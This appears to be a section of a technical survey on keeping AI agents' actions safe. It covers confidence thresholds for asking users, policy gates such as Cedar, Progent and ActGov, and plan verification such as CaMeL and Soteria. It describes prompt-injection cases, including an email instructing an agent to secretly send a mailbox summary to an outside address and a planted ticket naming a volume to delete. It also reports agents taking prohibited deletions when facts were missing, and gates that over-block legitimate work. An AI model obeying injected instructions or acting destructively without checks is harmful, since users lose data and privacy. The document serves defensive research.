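A threshold of 99.96% is useful only if the system can distinguish 99.96% from 99%. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases given a probability of 90% turn out right. Checking calibration near 100% takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.04%, a test needs about 7,500 cases with no errors. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* notes that most research on model uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers rather than agents.

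The most detailed test of cost-based asking comes from robotics. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sorts instructions into four conditions (clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe) and sets a cost for each response to each condition:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses the response with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the expected penalty is 5(1 − p) for executing it and p for asking, so the robot executes when p exceeds 5/6. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, p has to exceed 18/19, or about 94.7%. These thresholds are lower than 99.96% because the penalty for the worst error is only 20 times the penalty for an unnecessary question, whereas $5,000 is 2,500 times $2.

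Derner estimated the probabilities by having each model classify each instruction ten times and counting the votes. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and its settings. A unanimous vote can't separate a fairly safe guess from a very safe one. A standard correction gives some probability to the conditions that got no votes. For Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, it turned ten votes for "clear" into a probability of about 0.886, with 0.038 for each other condition. At those probabilities, the expected loss is 1.06 for executing and 1.00 for asking, so a gate that used only the vote asked about every clear instruction.

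CATWAY therefore combines the vote with the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner fitted the combination on 432 labelled household instructions, then tested it unchanged with three small models. The table gives the average cost per instruction. "New robots" covers a factory arm and a delivery robot, and TRUST-NAV is a smart-home benchmark by other researchers.

| Method | Model calls per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
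|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Act only if the vote leaves one plausible condition | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

Stating the costs in the prompt helped, but on average less than applying them in software. CATWAY's advantage over the simpler voting rule disappeared outside the household setting. Derner also defined the 120 variants after seeing test results and then chose CATWAY from among them, so the results may overstate how well it performs. CATWAY's caution also led it to execute fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

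CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, but a test of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to 2.1% for each model and setting. If an agent's guesses were wrong that often and asking a question cost $2, acting without asking would make sense only where a mistake costs less than about $95.

Repeated answers also share the model's assumptions, so all ten can be wrong about what the user meant by "old". When a mistake would cost $5,000, the system should ask the user regardless of the model's confidence, unless the user gave an exact identifier or exact field values match only one object.

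### When the evidence is incomplete

A lookup can also mislead if the data behind it has gaps. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and tools, but a fact about the environment makes the action prohibited in one and permitted in the other. In one pair, the user wants to delete a retired production database, and the rules require a successful backup within the last six days. The last successful backup is 13 days old in the prohibited version and three days old in the permitted one.

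The researchers then removed facts such as the backup's age from the output of the agent's ordinary tools. The remaining information was true, and no attacker was involved. In another test, agents could query an audit tool that returned all the missing facts. Nothing blocked prohibited actions, so the results measure the agents' own judgement. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Permitted task completed, all facts | Prohibited action, all facts | Prohibited action, facts missing | Prohibited action, audit tool available | Looked up the facts and got both versions right |
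|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.0% | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 3.8% |

The columns for missing facts count a task if any tested omission led to the prohibited action, which makes the rates look high; GPT-6 Luna's average across omissions was 7.9%. The two columns also cover somewhat different omissions, but when Zhang and colleagues compared the same omissions, the audit tool reduced prohibited actions for all ten models.

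A model can complete permitted tasks without making the necessary checks. With the audit tool available, Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of permitted tasks, but it had looked up the missing facts and avoided invalid steps in only 15.4%. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, often did not act even when the action was allowed. To limit cost and delay, the researchers tested only fast variants of GPT-6 and Claude, so these two models' results may not hold for larger models in either family.

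Missing data can also distort the count of matches. If the activity log for vol-18 is unavailable, a careless query for volumes with no recorded writes will return vol-18 as unused. Each lookup should distinguish "no writes" from "unknown", and the software should issue no handle if a fact it needs is unknown. The software can also fetch those facts itself, so the check doesn't depend on the model calling an audit tool.

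### Refusing without a confidence score

In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) calls this general approach structural abstention. Such a system can represent only the requests it can handle, so it declines all others without estimating its confidence. Statistical abstention methods, including CATWAY, produce a candidate answer and then estimate whether to trust it.

Wu developed the idea while leading work on a database assistant for sales staff, which ran for about two years. A language model helped users phrase a question, and ordinary software matched it against a few thousand templates. If a template fitted, the system restated the question for the user to confirm, then computed the answer with a fixed query. The matching software had to return either a question or an explicit failure, never the nearest approximation. After repeated failures, the system suggested questions it could answer.

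The matching software also had to detect contradictions. For example, a shop could belong to several categories, so a request that combined two of them might have no correct total. Similarly, a request for "the staging volume old-db" would be contradictory because old-db is in production. The software should report the conflict rather than drop the word that prevents a match.

Wu's principle for agents is that a component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. In practice, this means that once the user has confirmed an action, fixed software maps it to exactly one effect, which the model can't change. The principle can't hold literally, because a proposal always influences what happens next. Wu has not built such a system and presents the extension to actions as a hypothesis. He also gives no accuracy figures for the sales assistant,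 so his evidence tells us more about whether the design is feasible than about how often it succeeds.

The approach suits requests that recur in a few forms, and situations where a wrong action does more harm than a refusal. Deleting volumes meets both conditions. The approach does not protect against a user who confirms carelessly or a developer who writes a faulty template, and it does not determine which staging volume is the "old" one. Wu suggests combining the two approaches. For the invented account, the system could use structure to exclude vol-22 and the cost rule to decide whether to ask about the other two.

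### What agents gain from asking

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed information from long tasks in three existing benchmarks and compared agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. On MCP-Atlas, one of the three, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task when given all the information, 47% when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask. On a coding benchmark, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%. A task counts as solved here if any of three attempts succeeds, which is too generous a measure for deletions, because one bad attempt is enough to lose the data.

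Chen and colleagues' AppWorld-UL has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps. In each, the agent has to ask about a missing detail, report that the request is impossible, get confirmation, or combine these. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote code to operate the apps, succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks. The same model succeeded on 27.3% with ordinary function calls, so typed calls alone did not make it better at consulting the user.

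In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when its prompt included the user's answers and 12.8% when the user refused to give any. When it had to ask for the answers itself, it succeeded on 41.8%, though that figure counts only tasks in which it also asked every necessary question.

### How questions go wrong

Asking more questions does not always help more. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Users who receive too many questions may start answering without reading them, which leads to more wrong answers and makes asking less useful.

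Telling the agent that the user is busy makes it ask fewer questions, but its performance also improves less. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its average progress rose by 16.7 points.

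Agents also ask for the wrong information. In AppWorld-UL, agents that succeeded had asked all the expected questions, while those that failed had asked only 37–40% of them, and more than half of the questions the failing agents asked were unnecessary. Hard tasks may cause both bad questions and failure, so this is weaker evidence than the test with supplied answers. Chen and colleagues also found agents that asked vague questions, put several questions in one message and then confused the replies, or forgot the original requirements once they had an answer. Asking one question at a time and listing the candidates avoids some of these errors.

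An agent is unlikely to ask about a gap it doesn't notice. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents confidently guessed what the phrase meant. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents rarely asked about limits that the instructions left out, and Ji and colleagues found that signs of higher stakes only weakly affected how agents overstepped their instructions. More reasoning may not help, since the general-purpose reasoning agents that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

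Software can find some of these gaps by comparing records. In one AppWorld-UL task, a user's brother has sent money for a shopping order, but the amount doesn't match the total price of the items he listed. When the agent asks about the difference, it learns that he forgot to mention one item. A similar check could compare a volume's owner with the team that asked for its deletion. But if the user's colleague needs vol-17 for an audit next week and has told nobody, the lookup will still return one valid match, and neither the agent nor the user will have a reason to ask.

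## Checking each action against written rules

Once the software has issued a handle and the model has completed a typed action, the gate checks whether that action may run. It can block any action that someone has written a rule against, whatever the model proposes, but it can't determine what the user meant by "old".

### What the gate reads and returns

The gate receives the operation, its handles and its other fields. Most of the facts that matter for the decision are not in that input, so the gate also reads context from sources the model can't alter, such as the user's identity, the inventory, the backup system and a log of earlier actions. It returns "allow" or "deny" and records the decision and the reason.

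The AWS post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example that mixes the two kinds of input. A shop's agent may apply a bulk discount if the customer belongs to the platinum tier and orders at least 50 items. The tier comes from the signed-in customer's access token, so the model can't invent it, but the model supplies the quantity in its tool call. The rule can reject a quantity of 20, but it can't detect when the model has entered 50 for a customer who wanted 20.

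The gate also has to check the same record the adapter will execute. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol includes routing headers, which network equipment can read without interpreting the whole call. A gate that relied on a header alone could approve one action while the body of the call specified another.

### A finite set of actions

Bhattarai and Vu put this arrangement into mathematical form in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026). Their Finite Action Calculus has four parts, written F = (A, T, P, σ):

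- A is a finite set of action types, such as deleting a volume or adding a domain.
- T is the system of types for the actions' parameters.
- P is a set of predicates, which are tests with a true or false result.
- σ (sigma) is the authorisation function. It takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the company in the invented account has this rule in its handbook: "Agents may delete old staging volumes that have a backup, up to three a day." One formal version would be:

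```
allow delete_volume(volume, backups) when
      volume.environment == "staging"
  and now - volume.created     >= 30 days
  and now - volume.last_backup <= 7 days
  and backups == "keep"
  and deletions_in_last_24_hours + 1 <= 3

deny everything else
```

Here A contains `delete_volume`, T defines the volume handle and the two values of `backups`, P contains the five tests, and σ returns "allow" only if all five pass. The facts about the volume come from the inventory, and the count comes from the gate's own log. A test fails if a fact it needs is missing. The fourth test isn't in the handbook, but without that test an action could pass the backup test and delete the backup in the same step.

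Suppose that the tool accepts a handle for any volume and that the agent has deleted nothing today. The model makes two proposals, one for vol-22 and one for vol-18, both with `backups` set to "keep":

| Test | vol-22 | vol-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment is staging | Production: fails | Staging: passes |
| Created at least 30 days ago | Two years: passes | 14 months: passes |
| Backup within seven days | One day: passes | Three days: passes |
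| Backups kept | Passes | Passes |
| At most three deletions in 24 hours | First: passes | First: passes |
| Decision | Deny | Allow |

The gate protects the production database even if the model identifies "old-db" as the right target. But it allows the model to delete vol-18, although a program wrote to that volume yesterday and the backup was made two days before that write. Restoring the backup would not recover yesterday's data.

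A further test could require the backup to be newer than the last write. That would block this deletion today but allow it after the next backup. Requiring 30 days without writes, as the narrowest handle type did, would protect vol-18 for as long as programs use it.

### What the guarantee covers

Bhattarai and Vu prove that if the gate σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action that is outside A or for which σ returns "deny". The theorem follows almost directly from these conditions, so in practice it is useful as a list of conditions to satisfy.

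Complete mediation means every route to an effect passes through the gate, a principle Bhattarai and Vu take from computer-security work of the 1970s. It is probably the hardest condition to meet, as the stray administrator's credential in Kaya and colleagues' trials showed. Commercial gates have the same limitation. Amazon's policy engine checks traffic that passes through its gateways, according to AWS documentation, so it cannot control an agent that can reach a service directly. The remedy is to remove every other credential and network route and have the service reject requests that don't come from the adapter.

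The context must also be true, and the adapter must do what the approved record describes. The adapter doesn't appear in the theorem, but Bhattarai and Vu list it among the components a builder has to trust.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that each action is permitted. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a user who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

### Why the gate should not be a language model

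Language models can judge things that are hard to express as rules, but Bhattarai and Vu object to relaxing the condition that excludes them, because a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted content as a single stream of text. An attacker can imitate the words that mark an instruction as genuine, and a second model that reads the same text to guard the first has the same weakness. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that any learned filter has a nonzero probability of failing. Their proof is only a sketch and doesn't show how large that probability is, but even a small one matters because an attacker can try many times.

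Making the model deterministic would not be enough, because nobody could list in advance the texts that it would allow, even if it always gave the same answer to the same text. The volume policy has five tests, and a person or a program can work out exactly what passes them.

Some gates still use a model or a similar scoring service. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a rule on Amazon's platform that gets a score between 0 and 1 from a content-checking service and compares it with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the decision is only as reliable as the score. Such scores are safer when used only to deny actions that the other rules would allow. If a good score can also grant permission, anyone who manipulates the score can get an action through the gate.

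### Four systems compared

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user, which guards against paying a different Bob. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a substitute action or have the model reconsider. An action runs if no rule fires, so it goes unchecked if someone forgot to write a rule for it.

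Progent has the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues have a language model write rules for each task from the user's request. One such rule allows Slack messages to "alice" and nobody else. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, and an SMT solver then compares them with the old ones. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

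A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any wider policy needs approval. An instruction hidden in an email may persuade the model to propose broader rules, but it can't put them into force.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts each tool call and its circumstances into records with a fixed set of values. The records show, for example, whether the task permits the tool, where an argument came from, and whether an earlier step still requires the user's approval. A model drafts rules over these records, a solver checks the rules, and administrators review them before deployment. Software fills in some records directly, but a model fills in those that require reading text, including where an argument came from. If that model attributes an attacker's bank details to the user, the verified rules may allow a payment to the attacker.

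Amazon's version became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It uses Cedar, an open-source language of "permit" and "forbid" rules. No action runs unless a permit rule applies, and a forbid rule overrides any permit. The gateway also hides from the model any tools that the rules would always deny. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls. A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on what has already happened in the session.

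| | AgentSpec | Progent | ActGov | Amazon's AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the rules can see | User's request and the agent's history | Current tool name and arguments | Task permissions, history, provenance, target | Identity, arguments and time; earlier calls with Dogwood |
| If no rule matches | Action runs | Blocked | Blocked if outside the task's permissions | Blocked |
| Who writes the rules | People, or a model | A model for each task, plus fixed rules from people | A model, then administrators review | People, or a model translating from English |
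| Measured blocking | 333 of 422 programs flagged | Successful attacks cut from 39.9% to 1.0% | Successful attacks cut from 3.1–6.9% to 0% | No figures given |
| Legitimate work lost | Safe robot tasks completed: 58.6% → 54.3% | Little, by the developers' account | Tasks completed with DeepSeek-v4-pro: 87.8% → 75.5% | No figures given |
| Time per check | 1–3 milliseconds | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given |

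Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec's blocking by giving an agent risky programming instructions. They report that their hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. The rules flagged 333 programs, which is 79% of those the agent tried to run, or 91% excluding two categories in which the programs lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about 17% were false alarms. Checking took a few milliseconds, while a whole agent run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

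The results for Progent and ActGov in the table come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. Shi and colleagues got their 1.0% while automatically approving every proposed expansion of the rules, to simulate a careless user, so the figure reflects the quality of the model's rules without the benefit of human review. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion reduced it to zero, assuming the reviewers were alert to security. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which suggests a small burden on real users.

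Zhang and colleagues also ran Progent themselves. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, agents completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 75.5% under ActGov. Attacks succeeded in 0.8% of attempts under Progent and 0% under ActGov. On AgentDyn, whose tasks change more as they unfold, agents completed 21.7% under Progent and 60.0% under ActGov. ActGov had an advantage on AgentDyn because its developers had refined its rules on half of that benchmark's test cases.

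The advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76.7% without a gate. A policy that blocks whatever it doesn't recognise can score well on security while preventing the agent from doing most of its work.

These experiments test gates against attacks and dangerous instructions. They don't measure how often a gate would stop an agent that has misread an honest request, as with vol-18.

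### When the rules begin as prose

Critics of the gate have a good argument that it moves ambiguity from the user's request to the administrator's rule. An organisation usually has its rules in prose first, and somebody has to interpret them to write them formally. In this case, the handbook's "old" became created at least 30 days ago, "a backup" became one from the past seven days, and "a day" became any period of 24 hours. Each choice could have been different, but the gate enforces all of them exactly.

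Having a model do the translation can add further mistakes. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules from prose descriptions and a few examples. The rules stopped 87.3% of the risky programs, but the failures show what can go wrong:

- A rule about deleting critical configuration files recognised only the files and folders named in the examples.
- A rule against pouring liquids where they could do damage banned all pouring, including watering a plant.
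- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.
- A rule against collisions made a self-driving car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, where the hand-written rule adjusted its distances for following and overtaking.

For the robot, Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases. They give the same figure for precision, the share of alarms that were justified, but report a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the rules may have stopped nearer 71% than 96%. The model is also dated, and a current one would probably translate better, though it still could not determine which meaning of "old" the administrator intended.

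The problem is worse when a model writes the rules for each task, because the rules and the action then come from the same ambiguous sentence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to rules that are too broad. In the invented account, the rules could also be narrow and wrong. If the model takes "old" to mean created first, it may write a rule that permits deleting only vol-18, and the gate would then allow that mistaken deletion and block the correct one.

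AWS offers to translate policies from English for its own gate and warns that they "must be clear and unambiguous", but the handbook rule probably seemed clear to its writer too. The AWS example, which lets a named user process refunds below $500, translates easily because every term matches a field.

Defenders of formal rules can answer that translation happens before anything runs, when someone is available to settle the meaning. People can then review the result. AWS argues that even auditors without a technical background can read Cedar, which is plausible for a short rule. But one of its own examples shows how easily a reader can misjudge a change. A shop blocks bulk discounts on limited editions, then amends the rule to block them only when the order also exceeds 200 items. The extra condition loosens the rule, though it looks like a tightening. An order for 73 limited-edition items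 would have failed before and now passes.

A solver detects this kind of error reliably. It turns both versions into logical formulas and looks for a request that one allows and the other denies. AWS uses the same technique to find rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. The technique can also find permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely, and rules that always apply, such as one that accepts quantities of 100 or more and quantities below 100.

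Zhang and colleagues use a solver to test a policy against a safety requirement. The solver searches for records that would lead the policy to produce a decision the requirement forbids. If it finds any, they are a counterexample for someone to resolve. If it proves none exist, the policy meets the requirement in every case the records can describe.

For the volume policy, an administrator could ask whether any permitted deletion involves a production volume, and the solver would prove that none does. If the administrator also asked whether any permitted deletion involves a volume written to in the past 30 days, the solver would produce a case like vol-18. But somebody has to think of the second question, and anyone who does has already noticed the ambiguity. The solver compares formal statements with each other and cannot check them against what their author meant.

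Test cases are better for finding a difference in meaning. The software could apply the draft rule to the live inventory and tell the administrator that the rule permits deleting vol-17 and vol-18. An administrator who knows that vol-18 is in use would see the mistake without reading any code. The software could also obtain two independent translations of the same sentence and have a solver find a case on which they disagree. The first method tests only today's volumes, and the second can miss a wrong assumption that both translations share.

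The objection therefore applies to terms like "old" but not to terms like "staging", which corresponds to an exact value in the inventory. The environment rule protects vol-22 however anyone interprets "old". A team should rely most on rules of that kind and treat a term like "old" as unsettled until the rule's author has seen which objects it would affect. When a rule is missing or too narrow, a gate that denies by default blocks legitimate work, while one that allows by default lets the harmful action run.

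### Permitted actions that add up

A rule that looks at one call at a time can permit a series of calls that nobody would have approved as a whole. Under a limit of $500 for each refund, an agent can make ten refunds of $499 and pay out $4,990. A running total closes this gap. If S is the amount already paid in the period, x the new payment and L the limit for the period, the gate allows the payment only when

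S + x ≤ L

The rule's author has to decide what the total covers and over what period. A per-agent limit does little if a user can start ten agents, and a per-payee limit does not stop many small payments to different people. If the count of deletions resets at midnight, an agent can delete three volumes at 23:59 and three more at 00:01. The volume policy avoids this by counting deletions over the past 24 hours.

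Agents often send several calls at once, which can let them exceed a limit if the gate updates its count too late. Suppose the limit is three deletions, and an agent that has deleted two volumes proposes two more at once. If the gate reads the count for both proposals before updating it, each appears to be the third deletion, and the gate allows four in total. The gate has to check the count and reserve a place in one indivisible step, then release the place if the deletion fails.

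Dogwood can express rules about sequences of tool calls. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup for the same account returned a response within the past hour. The rule requires a response, not just a request, because a lookup may still be waiting for an answer when calls run in parallel. According to Wiggers in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood also covers approvals, rate limits and running totals, but its reference interpreter is not ready for production use.

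InfoQ (2026) reports that checks against a history can take longer as the log grows, and that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on rules with conditions about the past. A team that adopts these conditions loses the solver checks that help it find mistakes in translation. The gate can instead keep the total itself and give the rule a number, as the volume policy does with its count. A solver can analyse that rule for every possible count, but it can't confirm that the count is correct.

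A history also includes only the events that the gate records. Dogwood's conditions refer to events in the current session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* notes that sessions do not span accounts or regions. Enforcing a company-wide daily limit therefore requires a shared record outside the session.

Totals work best when harm grows with the number of actions or the amount of money, but they don't help when harm comes from a combination of different actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, and the two together do harm if the file's contents end up in the message.

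## Checking a whole plan and the data that flows through it

Stopping an agent from reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents requires tracking how the calls fit together and where the email's text came from, which a check on a single call can't do.

### What a single call doesn't show

The gate's log covers only the calls an agent has already made. Suppose the user in the invented account asks an agent to replace vol-17 with a smaller volume. The policy allows the agent to delete vol-17, but the agent then finds that it has no permission to create the new volume, and the data is lost. A check on the whole plan could have rejected it for deleting the old volume before creating the new one and copying the data to it.

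Some rules are even harder to enforce call by call, because an agent breaks them by failing to make a call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose policy requires an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes.

The origin of an argument matters because of prompt injection. Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes a user who asks an agent to fetch and summarise her email. One message says that, for legal compliance, the agent must also send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and must not mention doing so. The agent complies, and the user gets an innocent-looking summary. The call that leaks the mailbox is well formed, and an agent that handles email needs permission to make such calls.

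The same can happen with volumes. Suppose a contractor writes in a support ticket, "vol-18 is the old one and safe to delete". If the agent reads the ticket and proposes deleting vol-18, the typed action is identical to one based on the user's own words. Only provenance, the record of where each value came from, distinguishes the two.

### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer proposes that the model write out the whole workflow before any tool runs. For the email request, the workflow has three steps: fetch the messages, summarise them and return the summary. Each result gets a name, such as `emails_fetched`, so the model can write steps that refer to the messages before they are fetched. Since the workflow already exists when the agent reads the malicious email, the email can't add a step to it.

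The workflow can still be bad from the start, because a tool's description might contain an instruction to copy every mailbox to an outside address, or the user might ask for that. So ordinary software verifies the workflow before running it. One of Meijer's rules forbids any path from a source, the result of `fetch_email`, to a sink, the body of `send_email`, if the recipient is outside the company. Programmers already use code-analysis tools such as CodeQL to search for paths like this.

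In a later talk, Meijer has the model supply a proof with its program, and a checker validates the proof before anything runs. He credits the idea to research on "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s. The write-up of the talk, AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), adds a small example in Lean, a language for writing proofs. A plan can read a file, delete a file or finish, but the safety rules provide no way to prove a deletion safe, so no plan that deletes anything can have a valid proof. A plan that reads a file and counts its characters can have one, and the proof has to hold for every text the file might contain. The proof doesn't restrict which file the plan reads, and it gives no protection if the interpreter that runs the plan has a bug that deletes files.

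The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise its own work, so asking a model whether its plan looks safe, though easier, may not reveal the problem.

### Deleting foo.txt and bar.txt

Meijer's most useful example involves no attacker. An agent's `delete_file` tool accepts patterns, so `*.txt` deletes every text file. When the user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, the model proposes a single call with `*.txt` because that plan is shorter than two calls.

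To check the plan, the verifier needs a postcondition, a statement of what must be true afterwards, for both the tool and the task:

```
tool   delete_file(pattern)   every file that matches the pattern is gone
task   delete two files       foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
```

The call deletes every file that matches `*.txt`. Both foo.txt and bar.txt match, so the plan provably satisfies the task's postcondition. It would count as correct by this standard even if the call also deleted a hundred other text files in the same folder.

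The specification lacks a frame condition, a statement of what must stay unchanged. The name comes from the "frame problem", which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

```
tool   delete_file(pattern)   every file that matches the pattern is gone
                              every other file is as it was before
task   delete two files       foo.txt and bar.txt are gone
                              every other file is as it was before
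```

Now the proof fails because the folder might contain notes.txt, which matches `*.txt` and would be gone after the call, although the task requires it to be unchanged. The proof must hold for every possible folder, so one such case is enough to reject the plan. A plan with two calls, one for each name, passes.

Meijer writes out the frame condition for the tool only. That would not be enough to reject `*.txt`, because the task would still ask only for two files to be gone. Applied strictly, the four possible specifications give these results:

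| Frame condition | One call with `*.txt` | Two calls, one per file |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Rejected |
| On the tool only | Accepted | Accepted |
| On the task only | Rejected | Rejected |
| On both | Rejected | Accepted |

Without a frame condition, the verifier accepts the destructive plan. It rejects the careful one because the tool's postcondition doesn't rule out that deleting bar.txt brings foo.txt back, so the verifier can't prove that both files are gone at the end.

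In the invented account, the task would require that vol-17 be gone and that every other volume and every backup be unchanged. This rules out a plan that deletes staging volumes by pattern. It also rules out a deletion that removes the backups too, as happened at PocketOS, if the tool's contract mentions the backups. A contract can also be wrong. The script that deleted 48,218 live files was supposed to leave linked folders alone, and a proof that relied on this would have passed.

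### Whether planning makes agents less useful

Meijer reports no tests of his proposal. He writes that the effect of planning on an agent's usefulness "has not been formally measured", though he expects it to help. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, provide a later measurement. Their system translates an organisation's policy documents into formal rules, which a model drafts and people then check clause by clause. For each task, a model writes a plan with explicit branches, and Dafny, an automated verifier, checks three things:

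- Every call meets the tool's precondition, such as a payment being above zero.
- The plan can't get stuck, because at every step at least one branch is open.
- Every possible path through the plan obeys the policy.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel an airline reservation. The plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it is less than a day old. The policy also requires checking that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan lacks this check, so the verifier rejects it before any tool runs, and the model repairs it. During execution, a monitor checks each call again, because the verification may be incomplete and the agent may depart from its plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.

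He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. It broke no rules, while the best of the other systems complied in at most 93% of cases. It also completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best alternative for every combination of model and benchmark. Perfect compliance is unsurprising because the monitor enforces the same rules that the score measures. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence that a checked plan can help, but it comes from the plans, the monitor and a library of procedures verified in advance working together, in areas with standard procedures, such as airline bookings.

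Checks for dead ends are also useful when people write the workflow. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts a developer's workflow as a graph and finds steps from which the agent can't continue. The 2026 survey cites a set of 18 workflows, of which 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a policy requiring human approval.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a plan fixed in advance with provenance checks. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, CaMeL works like this:

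1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and can only return a structured value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
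5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, extract Bob's email address and send him a message about a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a step to the plan but can post a false address for Bob. The address carries a tag showing that it came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message. The policy also blocks the message if the address is genuine, so provenance checks prevent some legitimate tasks from being completed.

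Early results suggested that CaMeL reduced task completion only slightly. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL cut successful attacks on AgentDojo almost to zero and still completed many of the tasks. Later work found a larger reduction. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. At least 17 of the others failed because CaMeL blocked a legitimate plan, and in 22 the plan would not have done what the user wanted anyway.

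In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four newer models on the 21 AgentDojo tasks that involve Slack, a workplace chat service. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. A rival system that plans as it goes completed 14 to 18 with its own policies off, so writing the plan in advance seems to have reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. The provenance checks caused most of the reduction.

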